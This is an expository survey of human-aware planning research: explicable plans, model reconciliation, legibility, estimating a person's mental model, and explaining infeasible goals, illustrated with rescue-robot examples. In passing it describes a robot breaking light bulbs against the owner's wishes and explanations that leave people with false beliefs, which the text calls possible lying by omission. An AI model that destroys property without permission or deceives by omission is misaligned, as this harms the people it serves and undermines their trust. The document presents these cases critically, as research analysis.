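# When an AI agent should act as a human expects and when it should explain itself instead

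## The choice between meeting an expectation and explaining a departure from it

Human-aware planning is a field of artificial intelligence research on how an agent, such as a robot or software, should act when a person is watching it and has beliefs about what it will do. Those beliefs can be wrong because the agent may have newer information than the person, or abilities and limits she doesn't know about. The behaviour she expects may then be wasteful or impossible. The agent can still act as closely as possible to what she expects, or it can do what its own information favours and tell her what she has got wrong. Researchers have worked out both options, and mixtures of them, mostly on small examples such as a rescue mission.

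A robot in a collapsed building has to get from waypoint P1 to P17 while a commander outside follows its progress on an out-of-date map. The map shows a clear passage from P16 to P17 and a fire blocking the passage from P2 to P3, so she expects the robot to go to P7, follow the corridor to P15 and P16, and cross to P17. In fact, the passage from P16 to P17 is blocked and the one from P2 to P3 is open. The robot's best route goes through P2, P3, P4, P11, P13, P14 and P18, so its first move will look to the commander like a move towards a fire.

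*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) uses this version of the map and adds two features. The first is rubble between P5 and P6, which both the commander and the robot know about and which the robot can clear with some effort. The second is a door at P8. The robot cannot open locked doors, but it can use this one because it is unlocked. The commander believes it is locked.

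### Two models of the same robot

Automated planning describes a task with a five-part model, $M = \langle F, A, I, G, C \rangle$. $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is at P2". $A$ is the set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. $I$ is the starting situation, $G$ is the goal, and $C$ assigns each action a cost. A plan, written $\pi$, is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to $G$, and its cost $C(\pi, M)$ is the sum of the costs of its actions. If an action's preconditions don't hold when the agent gets to it, or the sequence doesn't reach the goal, the sequence's cost is infinite by convention. $C^*_M$ is the lowest cost of any plan in $M$.

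The rescue mission needs two such models. The agent plans with its own model, $M^R$, which contains what it believes about its situation, abilities, action costs and goal. The mental model, $M^R_h$, contains what the person believes about those same things. The expected plan is the best plan according to the mental model. If several plans are equally good, the person would accept any of them. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, distinguishes a third model, the person's model of her own task and abilities. An agent needs this third model to work around or alongside her, and the mental model to foresee how she will interpret its behaviour.

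The two models can differ in any of their parts. On the rescue map, they differ in the starting situation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where they differ in the actions. The Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. Its plan for carrying a block across a room is therefore to pick up the block, tuck the arm, drive and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the toppling problem expects the same plan without the tuck.

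In both cases a plan that is best in one model looks foolish in the other. In symbols,

$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad \text{but} \quad C(\pi, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

The plan is optimal in the agent's model, but a better one exists in the mental model. Neither party has reasoned badly. The mismatch is as large as it can be on the rescue map. The robot's route is infeasible in the mental model, where it crosses a passage that is on fire, and the commander's route is infeasible in the agent's model. The mismatch is smaller for the Fetch's plan, because the mental model treats the tuck as possible but unnecessary.

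### Changing the plan or changing the mental model

The agent can close the gap from either side. If it leaves the mental model alone and adjusts its behaviour, it looks for an explicable plan, that is, a plan it can carry out that is as close as possible to the expected plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, state two conditions:

1. $\delta_{M^R}(I^R, \pi) \models G^R$. Here $\delta$ gives the situation that results from carrying out a plan, so the condition requires that the plan, started from the agent's actual situation, reaches the agent's actual goal.
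2. $C(\pi, M^R_h) \approx C^*_{M^R_h}$. In the mental model, the plan costs about as much as the expected plan.

The plan may have a higher cost for the agent than its lowest-cost plan, and the difference, $C(\pi, M^R) - C^*_{M^R}$, is the conformity cost.

Whether a plan counts as explicable depends on what $\approx$ means. If it means closeness in cost, two equally short corridors are equally explicable even when the person had one of them firmly in mind, whereas if it means similarity between the plans themselves, the expected corridor is more explicable. The 2019 paper that supplies the rescue map starts from a looser requirement, defining its basic explicable plan as the lowest-cost plan that works in both models. Clearing the rubble between P5 and P6 meets this requirement, since both maps contain the rubble and the means of clearing it. But the commander still believes there is an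 open passage at P16. As the paper notes, she may well wonder why the robot is digging, because a plan that works in both models looks possible to her but not necessarily sensible.

The other way to close the gap is to keep the plan and change the mental model. This is model reconciliation: the agent explains its plan by correcting those parts of the mental model that make the plan look wrong. Write $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of corrections and $\widehat{M}^R_h$ for the mental model after the person has taken them in. The same 2017 paper gives three conditions:

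1. $C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$. The plan is best in the agent's model.
2. $\widehat{M}^R_h \leftarrow M^R_h + \mathcal{E}$. The explanation turns the old mental model into a new one.
3. $C(\pi, \widehat{M}^R_h) = C^*_{\widehat{M}^R_h}$. The plan is best in the new mental model too.

The third condition is demanding because people who ask "why this plan?" usually mean "why this plan and not that one?". If the robot tells the commander only that the way from P2 to P3 is open, its route looks possible to her, but the route through P16 still looks shorter. If it tells her only that the way from P16 to P17 has closed, she knows her own route is blocked but still thinks the robot is heading for a fire. She needs both corrections, but she does not need to hear about the door at P8, because her mistake about it never made the robot's route look worse than it was.

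Model reconciliation can leave a person with false beliefs. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes a given plan also the best one in the person's eyes, and it can be much smaller than the full list of differences between the person's model and the agent's. The person watching the Fetch robot does not know three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Learning the first fact alone is enough to make the robot's plan the best one she can think of.

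Chakraborti and colleagues, in the paper with the Fetch, use a weaker notion of explanation. They count any set of corrections that narrows the gap between the plan and the best alternative in the mental model, and they call the corrections "complete" only if they close that gap. Under either notion, every correction has to agree with the agent's model. This prevents the agent from explaining itself with statements that are false according to that model, but the statements may still be untrue because the model itself may contain mistakes.

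A person who has the right facts often still can't work out the best plan from them, though the discussion so far assumes she can. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) treats this as a separate problem. For example, someone may have the right model of a delivery network but not see why a certain schedule is optimal. She has no false belief for the agent to correct, so she needs help with the reasoning, such as a simplified version of the problem or a worked comparison with the schedule she had in mind.

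### Preferences, instructions and permissions

An expectation is a belief about what the agent will do. People easily confuse it with what they want the agent to do, have told it to do, or allow it to do, partly because the four often coincide.

Even the commander's expectations can differ from what she prefers, orders or permits. She expects the robot to go by P7. She might prefer that it take a longer route, past a room where survivors could be, without expecting it to do so. If she orders it to go by P7, the route becomes part of the task, and a robot that goes by P2 has disobeyed her, however good its explanation. She can also permit it to clear the rubble at P5 while thinking it very unlikely that it will.

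The difference matters because an explanation of the kind defined above changes only beliefs. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot whose task is to darken a room. It can adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving about, and the people in the room don't know this, breaking the bulbs may be its easiest plan. Suppose it does so and explains that it could not easily reach the switch. People now understand the robot correctly, and an observer who had known about its limited mobility might even have predicted that it would break the bulbs. The owner of the bulbs can still object, because the robot destroyed her property against her wishes and without her permission, and correcting her beliefs about its mobility changes neither fact.

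A designer can build a person's instructions, preferences and prohibitions directly into the agent's model. An instruction usually becomes the goal, as in Zhang and colleagues' setting, where a human gives the robot its goal. A preference can be added as a penalty on the unwelcome action, and a prohibition can be enforced by removing the action altogether. These then constrain every plan the agent considers, whether or not the person would have found the plan surprising.

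### Legible and predictable behaviour

Legibility and predictability sound similar to explicability but differ from it. Legible behaviour reveals early what the agent is trying to achieve. Predictable behaviour lets the observer guess the agent's next steps. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) illustrates all three with a robot that moves across a grid of squares and cannot go backwards.

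In the legibility example, the grid has three squares that might be the robot's goal, and the observer does not know which. If the robot's first steps suit all three, she learns nothing from them. In a legible plan, the robot's early steps rule out the wrong goals.

Predictability assumes that the observer knows the robot's goal, and it depends on how many ways of reaching that goal remain open after the steps she has seen. A first step that leaves the robot one way to finish is more predictable than one that leaves two. The book's predictability score is inversely proportional to the number of completions that remain in the mental model.

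In an example of explicability, a robot has one goal, and an observer expects it to head straight there. But the robot's arm sticks out and might hit the wall, so a detour is better for it. Only the straight path is explicable, because the observer's model contains no reason for the detour.

A plan can have one of these properties and lack another. In the predictability example, all the routes are equally short, so all are explicable, but only one is predictable. The detour around the wall is predictable but not explicable, because once the robot has started on it, the observer can see how it must continue but has no idea why the robot is taking it. The three cases differ in what the observer knows. With legibility, she is unsure which of several models of the robot is right. With predictability, she has a model but is unsure which plan the robot is following. With explicability, she has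 a definite model, but it differs from the robot's.

The terms have changed over the years, so older papers need careful reading. Zhang and colleagues use "predictability" for how easily a person can guess the next task in a plan, and compare it to what robot motion researchers had called "legibility".

### How the two approaches came together

Software designers have had a related rule since the late 1960s, the principle of least astonishment, which says that a component should behave as most of its users will expect. In robotics, according to the 2024 book, the first work on legibility and predictability was a 2013 study of robot motion by Dragan and colleagues. Motion is a comparatively easy case because it is reasonable to assume that people expect a robot to move in a straight line. There is no such default for a task with many kinds of action.

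Zhang and colleagues took up that harder case and introduced explicable planning. Their agent looks for the plan that minimises

$$cost(\pi) + \alpha \cdot dist(\pi, \pi_h),$$

where $\pi_h$ is the plan the person anticipates, $dist$ measures how far apart the two plans are, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the agent will pay to stay close. They saw the limits of this from the start. When a robot cannot find an explicable plan that is also cost-efficient, they wrote, it needs to explain the situation, and they left that as an extension.

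"Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation" (2017) proposed that an agent explain an unexpected plan by computing the difference between its own model and the person's, so that what it tells her depends on what she already believes. Earlier planning systems had justified their plans by reference to their own models, which the paper's subtitle calls "explanation as soliloquy". Such explanations help an engineer who knows the system from the inside and very few other people.

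At that point an agent could conform or explain, but it used a separate method for each. Later in 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues combined the two in the paper on balancing. Their algorithm produces a balanced plan by choosing a plan and its explanation together, trading the length of the explanation against the conformity cost. One reason to combine them is that conforming does not always remove the need to explain. If the expected plan cannot be carried out, even the closest substitute may puzzle the person until she hears why. A conference version followed in 2019. In the same year, Sreedharan and colleagues treated explaining as another kind of action within the plan, with its own cost. Ordinary actions can then serve as part of the explanation. For example, a commander who sees the robot open the door at P8 no longer believes that the door is locked.

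Most of this work comes from the Yochan Lab at Arizona State University and its former members and collaborators. As a result, the papers define their terms with unusual consistency, but they also repeat the same simplifying assumptions. The largest is that the agent already knows the person's mental model of it. Zhang and colleagues instead described the person's picture of the robot as "inherently hidden" and had their robot learn from people's judgements of its plans.

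## Estimating what the human expects

An agent cannot read a person's mental model, so it has to estimate it. Watching her do the task herself gives the agent the wrong information. Sreedharan and colleagues point out in their book that a person's own behaviour is evidence of what she believes about her own task and abilities, which may differ from what she believes about the robot's. For example, a commander who steps over a pile of rubble has not shown whether she thinks a wheeled robot could cross it.

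### Known and partly known models

Sometimes a designer can write the mental model in advance. Homes and factories often have a settled way of doing a job, which the designer can turn into a model of what people there will expect. On a rescue mission, the commander and the robot start with the same building plan, so the robot can keep an unchanged copy as its estimate of her beliefs while it updates its own plan of the building. Writing such models can take a lot of manual work. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, describe a model for a robot that moves a trolley with a person's help. The developers set the model's parameters by hand.

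A written model fails when the person learns something without the agent noticing. If another team radios the commander that the passage from P16 to P17 has closed, the robot can't tell that its copy of her map is out of date.

An incomplete model makes this doubt explicit. The agent lists $k$ items that may or may not be in the mental model, such as a precondition of an action or a fact about the starting situation. Each item is either in or out, so the list stands for $2^k$ possible models. If item $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being in, the probability of one particular version $M$ is

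$$P(M) = \prod_{i \in M} p_i \prod_{i \notin M} (1 - p_i).$$

The formula treats the items as independent, but often they are not. For example, the commander's beliefs about the two passages both come from the rescue map, so they are probably both old or both new. If each $p_i$ is one half, the formula still assigns a probability of one half to one belief being old and the other new.

Sreedharan and colleagues work through a mission on another map, where the robot has to get from P1 to P5. The robot is unsure whether the commander thinks each of two paths is usable, whether she thinks it can use its hands, and whether she knows that clearing rubble takes hands. These four doubts give sixteen possible models of what she believes. The robot looks for a conformant explanation, a single set of corrections after which its plan is best in all sixteen.

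If an agent is unsure whether the human's model of the task includes each of $k$ items, that model has $2^k$ possible versions. The agent can cover all of them by checking only two. The most permissive version includes every doubtful item that would make the task easier and none that would make it harder, and the strictest version does the reverse. A plan that works in the strictest version works in all of them, and if the most permissive version contains no better plan, none of the others does either.

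Covering every possibility makes the explanation longer. In the example, it has three corrections, and the commander already knew one of them, that clearing rubble requires hands. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that the method is also limited to optimal plans in classical planning, where every action has a definite result.

### Learned and assumed models

An agent can also learn to predict people's reactions without representing their beliefs. In the labelling approach that Zhang and colleagues introduced, people look at sample plans and label each step with the subtask they think it serves, leaving a step unlabelled if they cannot make sense of it. A program learns to predict the labels for new plans, and the share of unlabelled steps measures how inexplicable a plan is. Suppose a self-driving car turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left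 indicator. People can label the turn and the parking but not the indicator, so a third of the plan is inexplicable.

The same idea works for explanations. The learned model takes in a step and the facts the person has heard about the robot, and predicts whether the step will still puzzle her. The agent searches for the set of facts that takes the least effort to communicate and leaves no step that would puzzle her.

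A labelling model needs many plans annotated by people whose beliefs resemble the eventual user's. A model trained on robotics engineers' annotations would not predict that a user will be surprised when the Fetch robot tucks its arm. The score also counts only steps in the plan, so a robot that leaves out something people were relying on could still score perfectly.

An agent that has neither a model nor data can assume that the person's mental model is a simplified copy of its own. The designer deletes facts that the person probably doesn't know from the copy, including from the preconditions and effects of actions. Everything the agent can do still looks possible in the simplified model, along with much that it cannot do. If the designer deletes every fact, the agent is assuming that the person thinks any plan will work.

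Such a loose estimate gives the agent little to conform to, but it becomes useful once the person asks "why this plan and not that one?". The agent then knows which plan she expected and looks for the fewest deleted facts that show why that plan fails. This works well for "why not go through P16?" on the rescue map, since the robot only has to mention the blockage. It does not work for "why are you driving into a fire?", because the commander wrongly believes there is a fire and the method assumes that her beliefs are merely incomplete. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting her question individual steps in such cases.

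*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) also uses the person's question to find out what she expected. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it cannot grasp a cup, a language model identifies the object and the action, then searches the robot's records for a mismatch. The robot may not know that kind of object, may not have located this one, may never have learned the action, or may be waiting for some precondition. The search may also show that the robot can grasp the cup and the user was wrong to think it couldn't. This approach needs no estimate in advance, but it cannot prevent a surprise because it starts only once the user is puzzled.

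### Expectations that shift while the agent acts

A person who sees a robot fly will expect it to fly again, even if she didn't know beforehand that it could. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (Hanni and Zhang, 2021) presents a planning method that accounts for such changes in expectations. The agent starts with probabilities for the mental models the person might have of it and predicts how each of its actions will change those probabilities. It then judges each step against what the person will expect by that point.

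To make the prediction, the agent needs to know how likely a plan would be if a given model were true. Hanni and Zhang use a noisy choice model, the Boltzmann distribution:

$$P(\pi \mid M) \propto e^{-\beta \, (C(\pi, M) - C^*_M)}.$$

A plan is less likely the more its cost exceeds that of the lowest-cost plan. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the likelihood falls as this extra cost grows. When $\beta$ is zero, all plans are equally likely, and when it is very high, only the lowest-cost plans have any real chance.

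In their opening example, a robot fetches valuables A, B, C and D from a burning building. The supervisor expects it to take the shortest route and collect D first, but the robot is sensitive to heat and does better to start with C. Suppose she gives a probability of 20% to the robot avoiding heat. If it doesn't mind heat, starting with D costs 10 and starting with C costs 12. If it avoids heat, starting with C costs 10 and starting with D costs 13. With $\beta = 1$, a robot that doesn't mind heat would start with C about 12% of the time, and one that avoids it about 95% of the time. When she sees the robot go for C, Bayes' rule raises her 20% to

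$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.12} \approx 67\%.$$

Hanni and Zhang's own update adds a stage in which the person forms a temporary model from the latest action and merges it with her earlier beliefs, but it shifts her expectations in the same direction. After one surprising step, she expects further detours around the fire. The most efficient plan would now cut through a short passage near the fire to reach A, which would confuse her again. The active explicable plan goes around to B instead, though this is slightly less efficient.

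They tested the idea with 60 online participants, who watched a taxi collect four guests one at a time. Distant guests paid double. The researchers told participants it was early morning so that they would assume light traffic, but traffic was heavy. Each participant saw one of three schedules and estimated the traffic after every pick-up.

| Schedule | Guests | Payoff | Explicability score | Traffic that participants inferred |
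|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the taxi | G, C, B, F | 5.2 | 0.123 | Mixed answers |
| Explicable | G, B, A, H | −2.4 | 0.161 | Light |
| Active explicable | G, C, D, E | 4.2 | 0.143 | Heavy |

The explicable schedule lost money, and it also confirmed people's false belief about the traffic because the taxi acted as they expected. The active schedule gave up one unit of payoff but left them with a true belief.

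The study is small, with 20 people per schedule and a single hidden fact. Participants also knew what to look for because they were asked about traffic after each pick-up, while an ordinary observer would have to work that out. The method assumes that the person sees every action. If the supervisor looks away while the robot collects C, the agent will wrongly infer that she learned from that action.

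### Two errors of estimation

A wrong estimate can lead the agent to conform to an expectation nobody held, or to explain what the person already knew. The rescue map example shows how much each mistake might add to the total cost. Suppose the robot's best route costs 10, the detour through the rubble costs 16, and each correction to the commander's map costs 1. The robot believes she still has the old map, but she received the new one an hour ago.

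If the robot conforms, it digs through the rubble and wastes 6 units. She knows that the passage from P2 to P3 is open and expected the robot to use it, so the behavior meant to avoid surprising her does surprise her. If the robot takes its best route and explains, it wastes 2 units on telling her about two passages she can see on her own map. The waste grows with the length of the detour in the first case and with the length of the message in the second. Needless explanation often wastes less, but Sreedharan and colleagues warn that redundant information can also annoy people and may reduce their trust in the robot.

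Asking a question can take less effort than either. Let $q$ be the probability that she still has the old map. Giving both corrections without asking takes 2 units of effort. Asking "do you have the new map?" might take 0.5, and the agent then gives the corrections only if she says no, so the expected effort is $0.5 + 2q$. This is less than 2 whenever $q$ is below 0.75.

Sreedharan and colleagues call a plan for mixing questions with corrections a conditional explanation. In their example, the robot asks the commander whether she is aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed. She says yes, which makes the robot's plan the best one in every mental model still possible, and it has nothing left to explain. (Had she not known, the question would have told her.)

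An ordinary search for such a strategy adds up the costs of both possible answers, so a question seems not worth asking whenever one answer would still require the full explanation. To correct for this, the method multiplies the cost of the worse answer by a discount $\gamma$, and at $\gamma = 0$ it considers only the better answer. The calculation leaves out how likely each answer is, although the agent could work this out from the probabilities already in an incomplete model.

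Such questions also let the robot learn which of the person's false beliefs it can leave uncorrected. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them uncorrected can amount to lying by omission.

### When the agent's model is the wrong one

Model reconciliation changes the person's beliefs to match the agent's. Suppose the fire between P2 and P3 is real but the robot's heat sensor has failed. The robot's explanation would be short and make its plan look best, but it would be false. If the commander believed it, she would let the robot drive into the fire.

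Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, study what happens when a person with mistaken beliefs gives the agent a goal based on them. They use "expectation" for an outcome that the person wants and thinks her instructions will produce, which is closer to a preference than to an expectation in the sense used so far. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state, but the supervisor has mixed them up. She writes a reward function, a numerical score for the agent to maximise, that she thinks will make it press the safe switch, but it makes the agent press the unsafe one. No reward function would both look right to her and work, so there is no single "true" one for the agent to discover, and it has to work out the outcome she had in mind.

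The algorithm starts from the reward function and the mental model, and assumes the agent knows both. The human may want the agent to avoid states that no best plan in the mental model would visit, and to reach states that every best plan would visit. The agent then looks for a way to respect all of these possible expectations in its own model. If it finds none, it asks the human about specific states, such as whether it really needs to avoid one.

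On five kinds of grid world, the algorithm needed between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the domain and grid size. A simplified version of inverse reward design, an earlier method that infers one intended reward function, asked no questions and violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. The comparison supports asking questions, but the answers came from the program's record of the correct states rather than from people, who may misunderstand a question.

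The algorithm is guaranteed to violate no expectation only if the agent is right about the world. If we reverse the example, so that the supervisor is right about the switches and the agent is wrong, an agent that corrects for her supposed confusion will press the unsafe switch. The agent sees the same disagreement in both cases, so it cannot tell from that alone who is mistaken.

When the stakes are high, the agent should ask before it acts. Suppose it is 95% sure of its model of what the human expects, a mistake would mean a loss of 100, and asking a question that settles the matter would mean a loss of 1. Acting without asking then has an expected loss of 5, compared with 1 for asking. When there is no time to settle the matter, the agent should defer to whoever has better evidence on the disputed point. For example, a robot should usually trust its own information about its joints, but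 defer to a person about a corridor they have just walked down.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either the person or the robot starts with the correct model. The robot predicts the person's actions as well as its own. When she does something unexpected, it tells her what it expected and asks about the difference, and a language model works out which of them is missing a fact. The paper proposes an experiment about preparing a dinner party, in which the person and the robot would each have incomplete but correct information. Pooling their information is enough in that case, but not when it conflicts, such as when one says a passage is open and the other says it is on fire.

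Besch and colleagues let the user contradict the robot. If their robot explains that it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the robot changes its record. This corrects mistakes in the robot's perception, but if the user is wrong, it replaces a true record with a false one. For a missing object, the robot first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. A similar check before changing the recorded state of a drawer would take little extra effort.

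### Language models as judges of expected behaviour

An agent might ask a language model how a person would react to a plan, since these models learn from a great deal of human writing. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with the late-2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 20 situations, such as the Fetch robot tucking its arm, and asked whether an observer would find the robot's behaviour explicable, legible, predictable or deliberately ambiguous about its goal. On the plain versions of these situations, GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 human participants.

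The researchers then added a sentence saying that the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer. GPT-4 got one of the 20 right. In a video version with a blurred robot, 75% of human participants answered correctly. A version of GPT-4 with image input reported that it could not see the robot but still answered the question about the robot's behaviour incorrectly. An agent relying on such a judge could make sacrifices to conform to the expectations of someone who isn't watching. GPT-4 also changed its answers when Verma and colleagues repeated a question, but they used the highest randomness setting, where some inconsistency is unsurprising.

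A more recent test used conversations instead of plans. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot. Each model took the robot's role and rated how the person had felt. The models' ratings of enjoyment agreed fairly well with people's own, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.72, but all five models got the direction wrong on how strange the conversation had felt, with correlations from −0.44 to −0.67. This is a reason not to treat signs of enjoyment as evidence that nothing puzzled the person, although finding a conversation strange is different from finding a plan inexplicable.

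Language models seem to do better as outside observers. Lockwood and colleagues cite earlier work by Wachowiak and colleagues in which correlations with human judgements of human-robot scenes reached 0.82 to 0.83, although the models leaned towards positive ratings and understood video poorly. Newer models have replaced those in both the 2024 and 2026 tests, so the error rates may no longer hold. The test with the unseen robot is still a useful check on any new judge. Even a judge that passes it can only estimate what people in general would expect from the facts in its prompt. The agent has to find out separately whether this particular commander has received the new map.

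## When the expected behaviour is impossible

An agent may work out which plan a person expects and then find that it cannot carry out that plan. Such a plan is an infeasible expectation. The commander of a rescue robot, for example, needs to know why the robot cannot carry out the plan, because the reason determines what she can do next.

Sometimes the expected plan is impossible but another plan still reaches the goal. When the passage from P16 to P17 closes, the robot on the rescue map can still get to P17 by its own route. It should take that route, because the commander asked it to reach P17. It should also tell her that the passage is closed if the new route would puzzle her or if she might send someone else through the passage.

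If no plan reaches the goal, anything the robot does instead is a substitute the user did not ask for. The robot should tell her that it can't reach the goal and what is preventing it, early enough for her to try something else. If she asked for a picture of the room, she should decide whether a picture of the corridor will do instead.

The robot may also lack an ability that others have. For example, a locked door may stop the robot but not a firefighter with a key. If the robot reports only that the room is out of reach, the commander may give up on a room that her own people could search. The robot should explain that the limit is its own and whether it is permanent, like a missing arm, or temporary, like a low battery.

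A rule may also forbid an act that the robot is able to perform. Saying "I can't" would then mislead her, because she might try to repair the robot or suggest another way of doing the same thing. The robot should tell her which rule forbids the act and who can lift that rule, if anyone has the authority. It also shouldn't look for a different action with the same forbidden effect.

In planning software, a prohibition can easily be mistaken for an inability. If a designer enforces a prohibition by deleting the action from the agent's model, the model becomes the same as that of a robot that can't perform the action, and any explanation computed from it will give inability as the reason. It is safer to keep the action and add a precondition, such as "the commander has authorised this", which stays false until she does. The explanation can then cite the missing authorisation.

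### A closed passage and two ways round it

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, the 2019 version of Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati's paper on balanced plans, gives an example of a robot that cannot do what its commander expects. A Fetch robot has to take a picture at a certain spot in a damaged building, and the commander expects it to use the passage from P1 to P8 on the paper's map. A collapse has closed that passage but opened a way between P6, P7 and P5, which gives the robot its best route. The robot could instead go from P2 to P3, but it would have to clear rubble there, which would take a lot of effort.

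| Route | Can the robot take it? | Corrections the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected: P1 to P8 | No | Not applicable |
| Robot's best: P6, P7, P5 | Yes | P6 to P7 is open; P7 to P5 is open; P1 to P8 is closed |
| Nearest to the expectation: P2 to P3 | Yes, after clearing rubble | P1 to P8 is closed |

As on the first rescue map, the best route requires correcting her map about both the open passages and the closed one. The digging route requires only one correction because her map already allows the robot to clear a way from P2 to P3. Once she learns that the passage from P1 to P8 has closed, digging is the best plan she can find.

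The robot cannot avoid that last correction by conforming more closely. Suppose an agent wants to explain nothing. Its plan then has to be one of the best plans in the mental model as it stands. If the agent can carry out none of those, every plan $\pi$ that it can carry out satisfies

$$C(\pi, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h},$$

which means that the person can think of something better. Conforming alone is then not an available option. The agent can get close to her expectation, but it must explain the remaining gap or leave her to wonder about it. If the gap is small, she may not notice.

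The single correction is quick to send, but it leaves the commander believing the digging was necessary. If she later sends a second team to the same spot, she may tell them to bring shovels, even though they could go through P7.

### Showing that a plan or goal is out of reach

When the commander hears that her plan won't work, she is likely to ask why. If she has a complete plan in mind, the agent can simulate it up to the first action whose preconditions aren't met and tell her which precondition failed. Explaining the failure is harder if she names only a goal or makes a loose suggestion such as "go by P16 somehow", because the agent has to rule out every plan that fits.

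*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) addresses the harder problem of what an agent should do when it can't do what a person expects. In the opening example, a woman asks a taxi service for one car for herself and three friends, and the scheduling software offers two. She wants to know why one isn't enough. The useful answer is that a single car would at some point have to hold three passengers, and a new city rule allows only two.

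One method looks for the least detailed description of the task in which the goal is still unreachable. For example, a rover moves on a grid that contains rocks and soil samples, and it has a path to its goal only if the description leaves out the rocks. The soil samples make no difference, so the agent tells the person only where the rocks are and how they restrict movement.

Leaving facts out is safe here because, as in the simplified models described earlier, every plan that really works still looks possible. Write $\Pi_M$ for the set of plans that work in a model $M$, and $f_P(M)$ for the same model without the facts $P$. Then

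$$\Pi_M \subseteq \Pi_{f_P(M)}.$$

If no plan works in the simplified model on the right, none works in the full model either. The agent can explain why the goal is impossible using only the facts that rule it out.

The agent also needs only a rough idea of what the person knows, because a set of facts that rules out every plan for someone who knows very little also rules out every plan for someone who knows more. In the experiments, explanations were the same length on average in four of five kinds of task whether or not the program knew the person's model. Like the simplified models, the method covers incomplete beliefs but not false ones.

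The facts alone may not be enough, so the method also identifies the point that no plan can get past. In planning research, a "landmark" is a condition that every successful plan must meet along the way. An unsolvable task has no successful plans to take landmarks from, so the program takes them from a slightly simpler version that it can solve. It then tests them in order and reports the first one that the agent cannot reach after reaching the earlier ones. For the rover, this is a particular square on the grid.

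The same method handles a person's suggestions. The program turns "couldn't you go by P16?" into a constraint on acceptable plans and checks whether the task still has a solution. If it doesn't, the agent should say whether the goal is impossible altogether or only in the way she suggested. Her suggestion may also be possible but take far more time or effort. Sreedharan and colleagues leave that case for future work, but an agent should not describe such a plan as impossible, because she might accept the extra time or effort.

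They also ran two studies of which explanations people prefer, using a dialogue about moving a package. In the first, 95% of 39 participants preferred an explanation that named the unreachable landmark, with or without one failed plan as an illustration, to a list of three failed plans. In the second, 60 participants chose between the landmark, one failed plan, and both together. About 75% chose an option that included the landmark, but random choices would have given 67%, because two of the three options included it. The studies give good evidence that people dislike long lists of failures, but weak evidence that they want landmarks. Neither study measured whether the explanations helped people understand the problem.

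An agent also has to know that no plan exists before it says so. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* covers tasks that combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as position or battery charge. No general method can decide, for every such task, whether a plan exists. When a planner returns nothing, the task may be impossible, or the planner may have missed a solution. The thesis uses a bounded check, which can rule out plans up to a set limit. The agent can then honestly report, "I found no plan within this limit", and the commander can allow more time or try another planner.

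Sarwar and Ray (2025), in *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, look for waypoints that every plan would have to pass, the counterpart of landmarks in hybrid planning problems. They explain why a problem is unsolvable by naming a waypoint that the agent cannot reach.

### Naming the change that would help

Knowing why a goal can't be achieved doesn't always tell a person what to do about it. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) calls a small change to the task that would let the agent find a plan an "excuse". For example, someone tells a household robot in the living room to tidy the kitchen table, but the kitchen door is locked. The robot can reply that it could do the job if the door were unlocked. The change cannot simply make the goal true, so "if the table were already tidy" does not count.

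Most impossible tasks have several excuses, and some are more useful than others. In one example, a robot in room 0 has to get to room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1 and door 2 leads to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2 and the key to door 2 is in room 1, so the robot can't reach either key.

Moving both keys to room 0 would solve the problem, but moving either one is enough. An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes, so the robot should not ask for both. The robot could also ask someone to unlock door 1, but it could do that itself if it had the key. A good excuse identifies something the robot could not bring about itself, such as the position of the key.

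This tracing can be circular. If door 2 were open, the robot could eventually get the key to door 2, and if it had that key, it could open door 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues count the excuses in such a circle as equally good. A "perfect" excuse is a good one whose changes would be the easiest to make, by the designer's estimate.

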